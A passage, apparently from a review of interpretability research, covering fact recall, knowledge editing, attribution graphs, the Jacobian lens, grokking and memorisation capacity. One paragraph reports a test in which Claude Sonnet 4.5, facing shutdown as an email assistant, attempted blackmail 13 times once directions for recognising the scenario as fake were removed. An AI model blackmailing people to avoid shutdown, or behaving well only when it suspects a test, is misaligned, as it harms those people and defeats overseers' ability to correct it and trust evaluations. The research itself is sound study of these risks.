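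Hochman and colleagues applied the method to 2,000 facts in each of two models, Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B. Nearly all facts needed several layers, and the necessary processing ended on average around layer 5 in Llama and layer 8 in Qwen. In Qwen, 79% of the layer sequences skipped at least one layer, compared with 33% in Llama. For more than 80% of facts in both models, the search also found an alternative sequence, which was longer and ended much deeper in the network. They don't know whether the models use these alternatives in normal operation.

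Their results also complicate the three-stage account by showing that later layers often need more than a fully enriched subject vector. Supplying that vector alone failed to restore the answer for 45% of facts in Llama and 56% in Qwen, because later tokens also needed information from earlier steps. Hochman and colleagues suggest that edits can succeed by changing any step that recall requires, wherever the fact is stored. This would explain the findings of Hase and colleagues, but nobody has yet confirmed it by editing the layers in these sequences.

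The components that recall a fact can also depend on the format of the question. Elhelo, Globerson and Geva (2026), in *LMs as Task-Specific Knowledge Bases*, searched for the neurons and heads that a model needs to recall one fact in one format, such as an open question or a multiple-choice question. In OLMo-2-7B, removing the components for a country's official language in one format reduced accuracy in that format by 29–89%. Accuracy on the same fact in other formats, and on other facts in the same format, fell by at most 8%. The search penalised any effect on other formats, so the result shows that format-specific components exist but doesn't rule out components that several formats share.

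A model that reasons in writing before answering seems to draw on several of these sets of components. When Elhelo and colleagues removed the components for the format in use, Gemma-2-9B lost 20–72% of its accuracy on the locations of landmarks if it answered directly, but 12–30% if it reasoned first. Removing components for a different format reduced accuracy more when the model reasoned first than when it answered directly.

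Some evidence suggests that facts are stored in highly localised places. In *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026) searched Qwen2.5-7B for neurons that respond consistently to one person or place. For 99% of 200 well-known names, the best candidate neuron was in the first six layers. When they multiplied the activation of the neuron for Barack Obama by −3, the model's score for recalling facts about Obama fell from 1 to 0.12, while its score for Donald Trump stayed at 0.996.

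They then replaced names with "X", gave the X an average entity's vector and activated the neuron for the missing name. The right answer was among the model's top five tokens for 63.3% of the questions it could answer with the name present, compared with 1.8% when they activated another entity's neuron. The effects were weaker in the six other models they tested. Multiplying a neuron's activation by −3 is also more drastic than ablating it, since the neuron then adds the opposite of its usual vector.

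These neurons may be compatible with distributed storage. The Obama neuron also responds to misspellings of the name, so it may identify the person, while later components supply his birthplace or his wife's name.

### Edits that don't reach implied facts

A change to one fact usually implies changes to others. If the musician Prince had a different sibling, his sibling's profession might change too. *SUIT* (2025) tested three editors on 100 edits from RippleEdits, a benchmark for such consequences. The editors were MEMIT, which extends ROME to many facts and several layers, and two newer methods, AlphaEdit and SUIT. The examples in the table come from *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026), except the last, which illustrates a logical consequence.

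| What the edit should also change | MEMIT | AlphaEdit | SUIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| The sibling of "Prince Roger Nelson" (another name for Prince) | 13% | 100% | 100% |
| The profession of Prince's sibling | 26% | 48% | 50% |
| The sibling of the founder of Paisley Park Records (Prince) | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Who the new sibling's own sibling is | 19% | 21% | 26% |

The zero scores probably have to do with where the edits act. These editors change how certain layers respond to a subject's name, but a question about the founder of Paisley Park Records doesn't contain "Prince". If the model identifies the founder only in later layers, the edit has no effect. This problem arises only with chains of several facts. The low scores for logical consequences suggest instead that the model stores related statements separately.

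Edits can also change too much. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) reports that typical editors changed, on average, about 63% of the related facts that should have changed and about 65% of the known facts that should have stayed the same. An edited answer is therefore poor evidence that the model has replaced a belief about the world.

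### Recognising a name without knowing the answer

A model must also be able to decline to answer when it has no fact to recall. Lindsey and colleagues studied this in Claude 3.5 Haiku by asking which sport various people play. The model answers "basketball" for Michael Jordan but declines to answer for Michael Batkin, an invented name.

"On the Biology of a Large Language Model" identifies a group of "can't answer" features in Claude 3.5 Haiku that are active by default when a user asks a question. A familiar name activates "known entity" features, which suppress the "can't answer" features and allow the model to answer. If the name is unfamiliar, the "can't answer" features stay active and the model declines.

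Interventions support this account. Anthropic reports in its summary of the study that activating the "known answer" features, or inhibiting the "can't answer" ones, made the model answer quite consistently that Michael Batkin plays chess. The features therefore control whether the model answers, even when it has no correct answer to give.

The same arrangement can fail without any intervention. When asked for a paper by the AI researcher Andrej Karpathy, the model named a well-known one that he didn't write. His name was probably familiar enough to suppress the "can't answer" features, so the model produced a plausible title even though it couldn't recall any of his papers. Lindsey and colleagues examined only a few such prompts, so they offer an explanation for one kind of invented answer but no estimate of how often it occurs.

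*Do I Know This Entity?* (2024) had found a similar mechanism in Gemma 2. Steering the model with features for known and unknown entities could make it refuse questions about familiar names or invent facts about unfamiliar ones. The features came from sparse autoencoders trained on the base model, but they also affected refusals in the chat version. This suggests that later training used a distinction the model had already learned.

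*Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* (2026) finds that Qwen3-1.7B, unlike models that decline by default, normally attempts an answer. The paper attributes this difference to the training that follows pretraining. All 147 of Qwen's refusals in the experiment were on questions about the period after its training data ended, so a cue about dates, rather than an unfamiliar name, seems to trigger them. The study found no feature that marks an invented answer, but one may still exist because sparse autoencoders miss many features.

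### When the prompt contradicts a stored fact

A prompt sometimes contradicts a fact the model has stored. Given "iPhone was developed by Google. iPhone was developed by", a model could recall "Apple" or copy "Google". *Competition of Mechanisms* (Ortu, Jin and colleagues, 2024) studied such prompts in GPT-2 and Pythia 6.9B by converting internal vectors into token scores and changing attention weights.

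Attention layers influenced the outcome more than MLP layers did, and a few heads had especially large effects. Some raised the score of "Google" and others favoured "Apple", but both kinds attended mainly to "Google" in the first sentence. The heads that favoured "Apple", the stored fact, did so mostly by lowering the score of "Google", much as the negative name movers lower the score of a name in the indirect object circuit. Increasing the attention from a few of these heads to "Google" therefore made the model more likely to answer "Apple".

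Dotsinski, Thakur and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalizability of "Competition of Mechanisms"*, reproduced the main findings in both models. But the heads in Llama 3.1 8B were much less specialised, so competition between a few opposing heads may be typical of only some models.

In models that take images, the same conflict arises when a picture contradicts stored knowledge, for example by showing a blue banana. *When Seeing Overrides Knowing* (2025) found a small set of attention heads in the upper layers that affect the answer in these cases. Some strengthen the influence of the picture and others strengthen that of stored knowledge, and intervening on them could shift answers in either direction.

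*Vision-Default, Prior-Override* (2026) finds a less even balance between stored knowledge and the image. In five models, removing the most influential attention heads changed 68–96% of the answers that followed stored knowledge but only 0.8–7.5% of those that followed the image. The researchers conclude that these models follow the image by default and need additional heads to override it. The size of the imbalance depends on how the heads are chosen, and a different comparison raised the range for image-based answers to 1.8–40.6%. Removing groups of MLP layers also mainly affected answers based on stored knowledge, but less strongly. The researchers take this to mean that MLPs amplify stored knowledge after attention heads have determined which source the model will follow.

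## Intermediate steps between question and answer

Some questions require a model to combine several stored facts. When asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas, for example, a model might retrieve "Texas" before answering "Austin", without writing "Texas". Lindsey and colleagues looked for such steps in Claude 3.5 Haiku by tracing how features influence one another within a single forward pass.

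### Attribution graphs

They used attribution graphs, a method from *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues, 2025). It starts with a cross-layer transcoder, a second network whose features take the place of the model's MLP neurons. Each feature reads the residual stream at one layer and can contribute to the MLP output of that layer and every later one:

$$a^{\ell} = \text{JumpReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}^{\ell}\, x^{\ell}\big), \qquad \hat{y}^{\ell} = \sum_{\ell' \le \ell} W_{\text{dec}}^{\ell' \to \ell}\, a^{\ell'}$$

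Here $x^{\ell}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$, $a^{\ell}$ is the list of feature strengths, and $\hat{y}^{\ell}$ is the estimate of the MLP layer's output. JumpReLU sets every value below a threshold to zero. As with a sparse autoencoder, training penalises inaccurate estimates and active features. Because a feature can write to many layers, it appears once in the graph instead of once per layer. The transcoder for Claude 3.5 Haiku had 30 million features.

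The estimates are far from perfect. When Ameisen and colleagues replaced the MLP layers of a smaller, 18-layer model with its best transcoder, it predicted the same next token as the original for 50% of test prompts, which excluded prompts where the original was wrong or very confident. To study a particular prompt, they therefore add an error node at each layer and position, which supplies the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's estimate. They also hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values from the real run. The corrected network then gives exactly the same output as the original on that prompt.

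With those values fixed, the input to each feature is a simple sum. The edge from a source $s$ to a feature $t$ is the strength of the source multiplied by the weight of all the direct paths between them:

$$A_{s \to t} = a_s \, w_{s \to t}, \qquad h_t = \sum_s A_{s \to t}$$

Suppose a "Texas" feature has a strength of 4 and its weight to a "say Austin" feature is 0.5. The edge between them is then 4 × 0.5 = 2. If a "say a capital" feature adds 1.5 and an error node subtracts 0.5, the total input to "say Austin" is 2 + 1.5 − 0.5 = 3.

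About a hundred features are active at each token, so even a short prompt can produce millions of edges. Pruning removes about 90% of the nodes but loses about 20% of the behaviour explained. Researchers then group related features by hand and label the groups.

The error nodes guarantee an exact match in output, so the match is not evidence that the graph is right. The output would match even if the transcoder had learned nothing. Researchers therefore treat a graph as a hypothesis and test it by changing features in the original model. The graphs also leave out influences on where heads attend, because the attention weights are fixed. For example, the 18-layer model correctly completes "The National Digital Analytics Group (N" with "DAG", but the word "National" has almost no influence in the graph. Ameisen and colleagues suspect that the word mainly affects where heads attend.

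### Texas before Austin

In the graph for the Dallas prompt, features for Dallas activate features for Texas, while features for the word "capital" activate features that promote the names of capitals. Together these activate features that promote "Austin".

Lindsey and colleagues tested each link by setting a group of features to a negative multiple of its normal strength. Inhibiting the Dallas features weakened the Texas features but hardly affected the features that promote capitals, and the model named other state capitals. Inhibiting the features that promote capitals made the model give answers that weren't capitals.

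To produce "Sacramento", the researchers took the California features from a prompt about Oakland and activated them in place of the Texas features. This is better evidence than the inhibition tests, because a disrupted model could give many wrong answers but would be unlikely to name the capital of the state the researchers had put in. Similar swaps worked with places that aren't US states, though some needed stronger activation.

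### Rhymes chosen in advance

Lindsey and colleagues found that a language model planned ahead when writing the second line of a rhyming couplet, which has to make sense and also end in the right sound. Because the model writes one token at a time, they had expected it to begin the line without a plan and choose a rhyme only when it reached the last word.

Researchers gave Claude 3.5 Haiku the first line of a couplet, ending in "grab it", and the model wrote the second line, "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". Features for "rabbit" and "habit" were already active at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. Suppressing the "rabbit" features there changed the middle of the line so that it led towards "habit". The same kind of intervention at any other token had no effect on the final word.

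The researchers then activated features for "rabbit" or "green" at the line break in 25 other poems, and the model ended its line with the chosen word in 70% of cases. After "The silver moon casts its gentle light", for instance, it wrote "Upon the meadow's verdant green". They found features for planned words in only about half of the poems they examined. The transcoder may have missed the features in the other poems, or the model may not always plan.

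### Two routes through an addition

When Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, it uses two routes in parallel. One approximates the sum, with features for a number near 36 and a number near 60 leading to a feature for sums near 92. The other computes the last digit, with a feature for "ends in 6 plus ends in 9" leading to one for "ends in 5". Together they give 95, the only number close to 92 that ends in 5.

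When asked how it got the answer, the model described the method taught in schools, which is to add 6 and 9 and carry the 1. The graph for this longer conversation contained the same two routes as before, so the explanation didn't match the computation. Parallel routes might also explain why Mueller and colleagues had so much trouble finding a carry variable with distributed alignment search, although they tested different models.

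The feature for adding 6 and 9 is also active in texts that contain no explicit sum. One example is a citation to volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, where the model has to predict the year of publication. It can add the volume number to 1959, the year before the journal was founded, to get 1995. When Lindsey and colleagues replaced the feature with one for adding 9 and 9, the prediction changed to 1998.

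Naganna, Sijan and Kalita (2026), in *Are Arithmetic Heuristic Neurons Form-Invariant?*, tested this kind of reuse more systematically in three Llama-3 models. They wrote the same problems as symbols, word problems and Python code. For each format, they ranked the neurons in the later layers by their effect on the answer, and kept the neurons that ranked highly in all three. When they replaced the other neurons in those layers with their averages, Llama-3-8B could still add and subtract nearly as well as the full model. Removing only the shared neurons badly impaired arithmetic, while removing random groups of the same size had little effect.

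Many of the shared neurons resemble the features in Haiku. For addition written in symbols, 387 of them responded to the range of the result, much like Haiku's approximate route. Another 596 responded to its remainder after division by some number, and 808 to patterns in its digits, which is closer to the last-digit route. Some neurons count more than once. Unlike the Haiku study, the study by Naganna and colleagues did not trace how the neurons combine. Only 53.9% of the shared addition neurons had the same classification in all three formats, and the average for all four operations was 30.6%.

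They also took problems that a model solved in one format but not in another, and copied the shared neurons' activations from the successful run into the failed one. This corrected over 97% of the errors in addition and subtraction and 80–85% of those in multiplication. They conclude that most failures come from the state of a shared circuit rather than from separate circuits. The experiment is weak evidence for this, because they copied activations from layers where the model already computes or holds the answer. Copying in a finished answer would correct the output even if the failure started in a part of the network that the two formats don't share.

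### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

Training a transcoder takes a lot of compute, and people then have to interpret its features. A lens avoids both by converting an activation vector directly into scores for the words in the model's vocabulary. The simplest is the logit lens, which several of the studies of factual recall used. It multiplies a vector $h$ from any layer by the unembedding matrix $W_U$, after the usual normalisation:

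$$\text{logit lens}(h) = W_U \, \text{norm}(h)$$

The logit lens treats a vector from a middle layer as if it were already in the form the last layer uses. Suppose "spider" lies along the direction (1, 0) in layer 20, but the unembedding reads it along (0, 1). The logit lens then gives "spider" a score of zero, even though layer 20 represents the concept.

In July 2026, Anthropic researchers introduced a correction in *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*. They worked out how a small change to the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$ would change the final layer at the same position or a later one, $t'$. The derivatives form a matrix called a Jacobian, which they averaged over positions and over 1,000 prompts of ordinary text:

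$$J_\ell = \underset{\text{prompts},\; t \le t'}{\text{average}} \; \frac{\partial x^{L}_{t'}}{\partial x^{\ell}_{t}}, \qquad \text{J-lens}(x^{\ell}) = \text{softmax}\big(W_U \, \text{norm}(J_\ell \, x^{\ell})\big)$$

Here $x^{\ell}_{t}$ is the residual stream at layer $\ell$ and position $t$, and $L$ is the last layer. In the example, $J_{20}$ would turn (1, 0) into (0, 1), and "spider" would get a high score. If $J_\ell$ is the identity matrix, the Jacobian lens, or J-lens, gives the same ranking as the logit lens. Averaging removes effects specific to one prompt and keeps a vector's general tendency to make the model say a word, now or later.

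Hugging Face's *J-Space* (2026) compares the two lenses on Gemma-3-4b, an open model with 34 layers, using the prompt "FACT: the animal that spins webs has". The logit lens shows "spider" only after layer 26, while the J-lens shows "spiders" at layer 21. "Spiders" ranks first from layer 22 to 24, then words such as "legs" and "claws" replace it.

An older correction, the tuned lens, trains a matrix for each layer to predict the model's final output. On questions with an unspoken step, it tends to show the answer instead of that step. Neel Nanda of Google DeepMind explains why in *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026), a set of reviews that Anthropic invited. A matrix trained to predict the output learns that a representation of "spider" usually leads to the output "eight". A Jacobian measures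 only the effect of a change too small to set off the later steps of the computation. Nanda also points out that most of the J-lens's measured advantage over the logit lens comes from including later tokens, since a model may represent a concept long before it outputs the corresponding word.

### Swapping concepts

Each word in the vocabulary has its own J-lens direction at each layer. To replace one concept with another, the researchers put the directions for the two words side by side in a matrix $V$, read how much of each the activation contains, and exchange the two amounts:

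$$c = V^{\dagger} h, \qquad h_{\text{new}} = h + V\big(\sigma(c) - c\big)$$

Here $V^{\dagger}$ is the pseudoinverse of $V$, and $\sigma$ swaps the two numbers in $c$. For example, an activation with 3 units of "spider" and none of "ant" becomes one with 3 units of "ant" and none of "spider". The rest of the vector stays the same.

For the prompt "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", replacing "spider" with "ant" changed Claude Sonnet 4.5's answer from 8 to 6. The finding about rhymes also held in this newer model when tested with the same method. After a line ending in "night", Sonnet 4.5 planned to end the next one with "fight". Replacing "fight" with "light" changed both the rhyme and the word before it, from "the coming fight" to "the morning light".

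In a test of 50 questions that each had one unspoken step, the swap made the predicted answer the most probable one in 54% of trials with Claude Haiku 4.5, and in 70% with both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5. The intermediate results of longer computations also appear in order. When Opus 4.5 worked out (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, the J-lens ranked 21 first, then 42 about 8% of the network's depth later, and 49 only near the end.

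Swapping intermediate concepts such as "spider" took effect earlier than swapping the answers directly, by a median of about 17% of the network's depth. If the concept swap worked only because the direction for "spider" already contains some of the answer "8", both swaps should have started to work at the same depth.

A second control tested whether the J-lens directions matter more than other directions that encode the same concept. The researchers found each concept's direction without the lens, by averaging activations over prompts that implied the concept. They then split this direction into a J-space component, made up of at most 25 J-lens directions, and a remainder. The J-space component accounted for only 10–15% of the variance. The table shows how often each swap produced the predicted answer on 90 questions.

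| What the researchers swapped | Predicted answer |
|---|---|
| J-lens directions for the two words | 60% |
| J-space component of the averaged directions | 61% |
| Remainder | 28% |
| Remainder, with the J-space component held fixed | 6% |

So even when the remainder had an effect, it mostly worked by changing the J-space component in later layers.

A model can also use the same representation to answer several questions. Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes prompts about the capital, language, continent and currency of France. When the representation of "France" was replaced with that of "China" in the same way for each prompt, the model answered "Beijing", "Chinese", "Asia" and "Yuan". This was among the more successful examples. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, the swap produced the predicted answer in 76 of 192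 trials, and in 101 when its strength was doubled. It worked best for countries and poorly for numbers, and most failures involved concepts that had only a weak J-lens reading before the swap.

### What the model can do without the J-space

The J-lens directions don't control everything a model does with a concept. The researchers gave Sonnet 4.5 passages in Spanish that never mentioned the language, followed by various tasks, and swapped "Spanish" for "French" at the tokens of the question.

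| Task | Normal answer | Answer after the swap |
|---|---|---|
| Name the language | Spanish | French |
| Name a famous author who wrote in it | Gabriel García Márquez | Victor Hugo |
| Give its word for "hello" | Hola | Bonjour |
| Name the currency before the euro | Peseta | Franc |
| Continue the passage | Spanish text | Spanish text |
| Say whether a passage with an added French sentence changes language | Yes | Yes |

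Results were similar for eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the J-lens readings about equally often in every task, so a word's appearance there doesn't prove that the model is using it. However, the swap covered only the question, so the model could have continued in Spanish by attending to the unedited passage. That would be a simpler explanation than a separate way of representing the language.

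A test with line lengths avoids this problem, because the researchers made the swap at every position. Gurnee and colleagues found in 2025 that a model has to track the number of characters in a line to know where to break it. When Sonnet 4.5 only had to continue a text, no numbers appeared in the J-lens readings, and swapping counts in the forties for counts in the sixties didn't move the line break. When it had to state the length of a line, numbers did appear, and the swap changed its answer from 46 to 65. Numbers appeared even more often when it had to give only the first letter of the number, and the swap changed its answer from "F" to "S".

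The researchers also removed the ten strongest J-lens directions at every position over a range of layers. They kept the directions for words the model was about to say, so that the removal would affect its reasoning rather than its output. The model's text remained fluent, and most next-token predictions on ordinary documents changed much less than answers to questions that required an unstated intermediate step. Accuracy on those questions fell from almost perfect to near zero when directions were removed over the widest range of layers.

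Across 14 tasks, the model's performance barely changed on multiple-choice questions, sentiment classification and finding answers in a passage. On analogies, translation, summaries and sonnets, it fell below that of the smaller Haiku 4.5. Performance on school maths problems fell much less when the model wrote out its reasoning, presumably because the intermediate results were then in the text.

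The paper describes tasks that survive the ablation as automatic and the others as flexible. This distinction is hard to test because the paper also suggests defining "automatic" as independent of the J-space, which makes automatic tasks survive the ablation by definition. One result also fits poorly with the ordinary meaning of the word. Anthropic's summary lists recalling simple facts among the things that don't need the J-space, yet the ablation lowered performance on TriviaQA, a set of general-knowledge questions, below Haiku 4.5's level. The researchers acknowledge that they can't predict which tasks will depend on the J-space.

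### Objections to the lens

The J-lens can only identify concepts that have a single token. "Prompt injection", a term for hidden instructions that try to hijack a model, appears as "prompt" and "injection", and a reader has to notice that they belong together. A list containing "spider" and "eight" also doesn't show how the two are related. The researchers acknowledge both limitations and think the single-token limit explains some of the failed swaps. They have begun to derive directions for longer phrases.

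J-lens readings from roughly the first third of the layers are mostly noise. Either those layers contain nothing the model could put into words, or the lens can't read what they contain. To test whether the network's processing really changes around that depth, the researchers replaced a country's name in a sentence with a mixture of two countries' embeddings and measured, without the lens, which country's activations the result was closer to. In the early layers, the activations followed the proportions of the mixture. From about 38% of the way through the network, they switched sharply from one country to the other. This suggests that the boundary is real, but the early layers could still contain concepts in a form the lens misses.

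Another objection is that the results follow from next-token training. A model that predicts text needs directions that make words more probable, and the J-lens picks out those directions, so changing them is bound to change what the model says. The paper concedes that this is expected when the model names the concept itself. The objection is weaker for the spider prompt, where the swap changed the number the model gave, although the model never said "spider" or "ant". The researchers also added the direction for "lightning" to a prompt that asked the model whether it noticed an implanted thought. The model said "lightning" only when it reached the point in its answer where it named the thought.

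Nanda thinks training helps explain why the lens works. Many parts of a network have to use the same direction for "basketball", and since the model sometimes outputs the word, the direction that produces it is a natural choice. He finds the evidence for a store of intermediate results convincing but is more doubtful about some of the experiments with long outputs.

In one experiment, Sonnet 4.5 played an email assistant with an opportunity to blackmail an executive who was about to shut it down. It never did so in 180 attempts, and the J-lens readings included "fake" and "fictional". After the researchers removed the directions for such words, it attempted blackmail 13 times. They conclude that recognising the test had contributed to its good behaviour. Nanda objects that the ablation also makes the model less likely to write those words in its reasoning, which could itself change what it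 does next.

Nanda's team had mixed results when it ran tests on an open model, Qwen 3.6 27B. The team replicated the finding that the model uses English concepts when it works in other languages, and had moderate success with instructions to think about a concept while copying an unrelated text. The experiments on poetry and arithmetic failed, which Nanda says could be due to his team's mistakes or to a weaker model. For questions with an unspoken step, swapping the answers worked better than swapping the intermediate concepts. The model may therefore have reached "Paris" by combining a general notion of Frenchness with "capital city", without first identifying France. Nanda suspects that the questions were too easy. Until someone repeats the test with harder questions, the best evidence for this kind of reasoning in the J-space comes from Claude models.

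### Is the J-space a workspace?

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, an account of how people become aware of some of what their brains process. The theory holds that many specialised processes run in parallel, and that information becomes available for speech and reasoning when it enters a small workspace that all the processes can access. The researchers argue that the J-space has a similar function in a language model, but they take no position on whether models have subjective experiences.

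There is some evidence of such sharing in the weights. In the middle of the network, MLP layers amplify J-lens directions about ten times as much as random ones, and a small group of attention heads copies these directions between positions. Ablating those heads reduced the rate at which the model reported an implanted concept from 54% to 9%, but changed its next-token prediction at only 5% of positions in ordinary text.

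Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, two of the neuroscientists who developed the theory, called the work a landmark but had several doubts. In the brain, information enters the workspace abruptly or not at all, and the first draft of their commentary noted that the paper had not shown this for the J-space. The researchers then added the experiment with mixed countries, which found a similarly sharp switch. In a later addition, Dehaene and colleagues accept that the J-space quickly settles on one of the two possibilities, but they say it is still unclear whether its capacity is limited in the same way as the human workspace's.

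They also thought the J-space held too much, because the researchers had estimated that about 25 J-lens directions are active at once, whereas people can usually hold three or four items in mind. In a follow-up test, the model read lists of unrelated words, and only about six of the words it had read appeared in the J-lens readings at any point, with one or two at any single layer. When the model read a list of 80 animals, almost all 80 words appeared in the readings within the first few items, including many it hadn't read yet. The readings seem to reflect the category "animals" rather than 80 separate memories, so counting directions overstates how many ideas the J-space holds.

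The theory also predicts dedicated workspace neurons in the brain, while the J-space shares the residual stream with the rest of the model's computation. Brain activity circulates in loops that can sustain a thought, whereas a forward pass runs through the layers only once. Dehaene and Naccache suggest that successive layers, and the text a model writes and rereads, may partly replace those loops.

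## How training data becomes internal mechanisms

A network that answers every training example correctly may have memorised the answers or found a rule that produces them. Researchers can tell which by holding back some examples, since memorised answers don't help with those. It is harder to work out what the rule is and when the network acquired it. The most complete study of these questions concerns addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as on a clock with 113 hours, so 100 + 20 = 7.

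### Adding on a circle

In *Progress measures for grokking via mechanistic interpretability*, Nanda, Chan and colleagues (2023) trained a one-layer transformer on 30% of the 12,769 possible pairs of numbers. It soon got all the training pairs right but did badly on the rest. After around 10,000 passes through the training data, its accuracy on the other pairs climbed to nearly 100%. Power and colleagues had reported such delayed generalisation in 2022 and called it grokking.

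From the weights and activations, Nanda and colleagues worked out the algorithm:

1. The embedding places each number $a$ on a circle by encoding $\cos(wa)$ and $\sin(wa)$, where $w = 2\pi k/113$ and $k$ is a whole number, the frequency.
2. The attention and MLP layers find the position of the sum using identities from school trigonometry, such as $\cos(w(a+b)) = \cos(wa)\cos(wb) - \sin(wa)\sin(wb)$.
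3. The output weights give each possible answer $c$ the score

$$\text{logit}(c) \approx \sum_k \alpha_k \cos\big(w_k(a + b - c)\big)$$

where $\alpha_k$ is the weight of each frequency. Every cosine reaches its maximum of 1 when $c$ is the right answer. The wrapping takes care of itself, because adding 113 to a number brings it back to the same point on the circle.

The network used five frequencies: 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. A single frequency would barely separate the right answer from some wrong ones. With $k = 14$ alone, an answer that is wrong by 8 scores 0.998, and the right answer scores 1. With all five weighted equally, the same wrong answer scores about 1.4 and the right answer scores 5.

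Cosines of this form explained 95% of the variance in the network's logits. Removing any one of the five frequencies from the logits raised the loss considerably, while removing everything except the five frequencies reduced the loss by 70%. This evidence is more complete than the evidence for most claims about the algorithm in a trained network.

Other networks may solve the problem differently. In the "pizza" algorithm, which Zhong and colleagues described in 2023, a network averages the two numbers' positions on the circle. The average lies in the direction halfway between them, which is enough to identify the sum. But if the numbers are on opposite sides of the circle, the average is close to the centre and gives almost no signal.

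Circles also appear in quite different networks. *A Mechanistic Study of Algorithmic Generalization in Diffusion Models on Modular Arithmetic* (2026) found grokking and the same trigonometric identities in an image generator that learned addition from pictures. According to *On the Mechanism and Dynamics of Modular Addition* (2026), a network's random starting weights determine which frequency each neuron ends up with. It is less clear why gradient descent finds waves at all. *Probability-Signature Dynamics* (2026) points out that a network that can represent addition with waves won't necessarily learn to do so.

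### The circuit before the jump

The circuit grew gradually, well before accuracy on new pairs rose. Nanda and colleagues tracked its growth with two measures: the loss when they kept only the five final frequencies in the logits, and the loss on the training pairs when they removed those frequencies.

| Epochs | Loss with only the five frequencies | Training loss without them | Loss on new pairs |
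|---|---|---|---|
| 0–1,400 | High | Falls | High |
| 1,400–9,400 | Starts to fall | Rises | High |
| 9,400–14,000 | Keeps falling | Levels off | Drops suddenly |

In the first period, the network memorised the training pairs without using the five frequencies. In the second, it came to depend on the circuit that uses those frequencies, even for pairs it had already memorised. Accuracy on unseen pairs jumped only in the third period, as the network lost its memorised answers.

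Nanda and colleagues attribute this loss to weight decay, a common training rule that shrinks every weight slightly at each step. The circuit needs smaller weights than memorisation does, so weight decay favours it once it works. Their networks did not grok without weight decay or a similar constraint. With enough training data, their accuracy on new pairs rose without delay. Barez and colleagues note that a later account, in which a memorising circuit and a generalising one compete, correctly predicted "ungrokking", where a network that has learned the rule can go back to memorising if researchers keep training it on too few examples.

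*Latent Algorithmic Structure Precedes Grokking* (2026) argues that grokking only sharpens an algorithm that is already there. Some networks in the study learned from data with so many wrong labels that their accuracy was 0.40%. The researchers took the phases of the waves (how far each is shifted) from the weights and built an idealised network with the same phases, which reached 95.8%. Because the researchers supplied the clean waves themselves, this is good evidence that the original networks had learned the right phases, but weaker evidence that they had a working algorithm.

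None of this makes grokking predictable, because calculating the two measures requires knowing which five frequencies the network will end up with. Language models also train on far more data, usually with few repetitions. Barez and colleagues caution that nobody has shown that the quantitative findings apply to large-scale pretraining.

### How much a model can memorise

With ordinary text, it is hard to separate memorisation from generalisation, because a good model can often complete a sentence it has never seen. Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, avoided the problem by training small GPT-style models on random tokens, which follow no rule. Each token was one of 2,048 possibilities and therefore contained 11 bits of information, so a sequence of 64 tokens contained 704 bits. The amount a model has memorised is the number of bits it saves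 when someone uses its predictions to compress the data:

$$\text{memorised bits} = N \cdot 64 \cdot 11 - \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big(-\log_2 p(x_i)\big)$$

Here $N$ is the number of sequences and $p(x_i)$ is the probability the trained model gives to sequence $i$. If the model gives every token in a sequence a probability of ½, the sequence takes 64 bits to encode instead of 704, so the model has memorised 640 bits.

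As the amount of training data increased, the information the models stored rose and then levelled off at about 3.6 bits per weight. One model with 6.9 million weights could store about 25 million bits, or around 36,000 sequences. Using 32 bits for each weight instead of 16 raised the average only from 3.51 to 3.83 bits per weight, so the models did not use most of the extra precision for storage.

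The estimate is a lower bound, since gradient descent may not find the most efficient way to store the data. It also depends on the task and the training. Allen-Zhu and Li found that models stored about 2 bits per weight for facts in invented biographies when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) measured 0.78 bits per weight for random labels in another family of transformers.

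Basareh, Sanjay and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Much Information Can We Fit inside a Transformer?* that transformers can store facts at a much better rate than limited training has shown. They trained one-layer transformers on up to 49,920 random facts, for as many as 40,000 passes, and searched for the narrowest model that could learn them all. The number of facts a model could learn grew exponentially with its width. If this trend continued, most of the information would have to be in the embedding table, which gains rows as the number of facts grows. The attention and MLP weights couldn't hold it, because their number grows only with the square of the width, random facts can't be compressed, and a weight can't store more bits than its number format has.

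At 3.6 bits per weight, a model with 8 billion weights could store about 29 billion bits. If it trained on 15 trillion tokens, as some models of this size have, its capacity would be about 0.002 bits per token, so it could have stored only a tiny part of the text word for word. Morris and colleagues also trained models on real text with duplicates removed. The models memorised individual passages until the data exceeded their capacity. With more data, they memorised less and began to predict new text better. With the largest datasets, they completed passages from their training data hardly more often than passages they had never seen.

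### Separating recitation from reasoning

Models trained on ordinary web data recite some passages word for word. In *From Memorization to Reasoning in the Spectrum of Loss Curvature*, Merullo, Vatsavaya and colleagues (2025) used curvature to try to find the parts of the weights responsible. Curvature measures how sharply the loss bends upwards when the weights move in a given direction. A memorised passage depends on precise weights, so its loss curves sharply in some directions. Those directions differ from one passage to the next and matter little for other text. When the loss is averaged over many texts, it therefore looks nearly flat in those directions but stays curved in directions that matter for many texts.

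To apply this to a weight matrix $W$, the researchers recorded the activations going into it and the gradients coming back. These give two sets of perpendicular directions, $v_j$ for the inputs and $u_i$ for the outputs, with strengths $\mu_j$ and $\lambda_i$. They then wrote the matrix as a sum:

$$W = \sum_{i,j} C_{ij}\, u_i v_j^\top, \qquad \text{curvature of term } (i,j) \approx \lambda_i \mu_j$$

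Researchers removed the flattest terms from MLP matrices in three of the 32 layers of OLMo-2 7B, keeping 60% of the total curvature. The table shows how much of its original accuracy the model kept.

| Task | Accuracy kept |
|---|---|
| Logical reasoning | 95–106% |
| Questions with the source text supplied | 93–99% |
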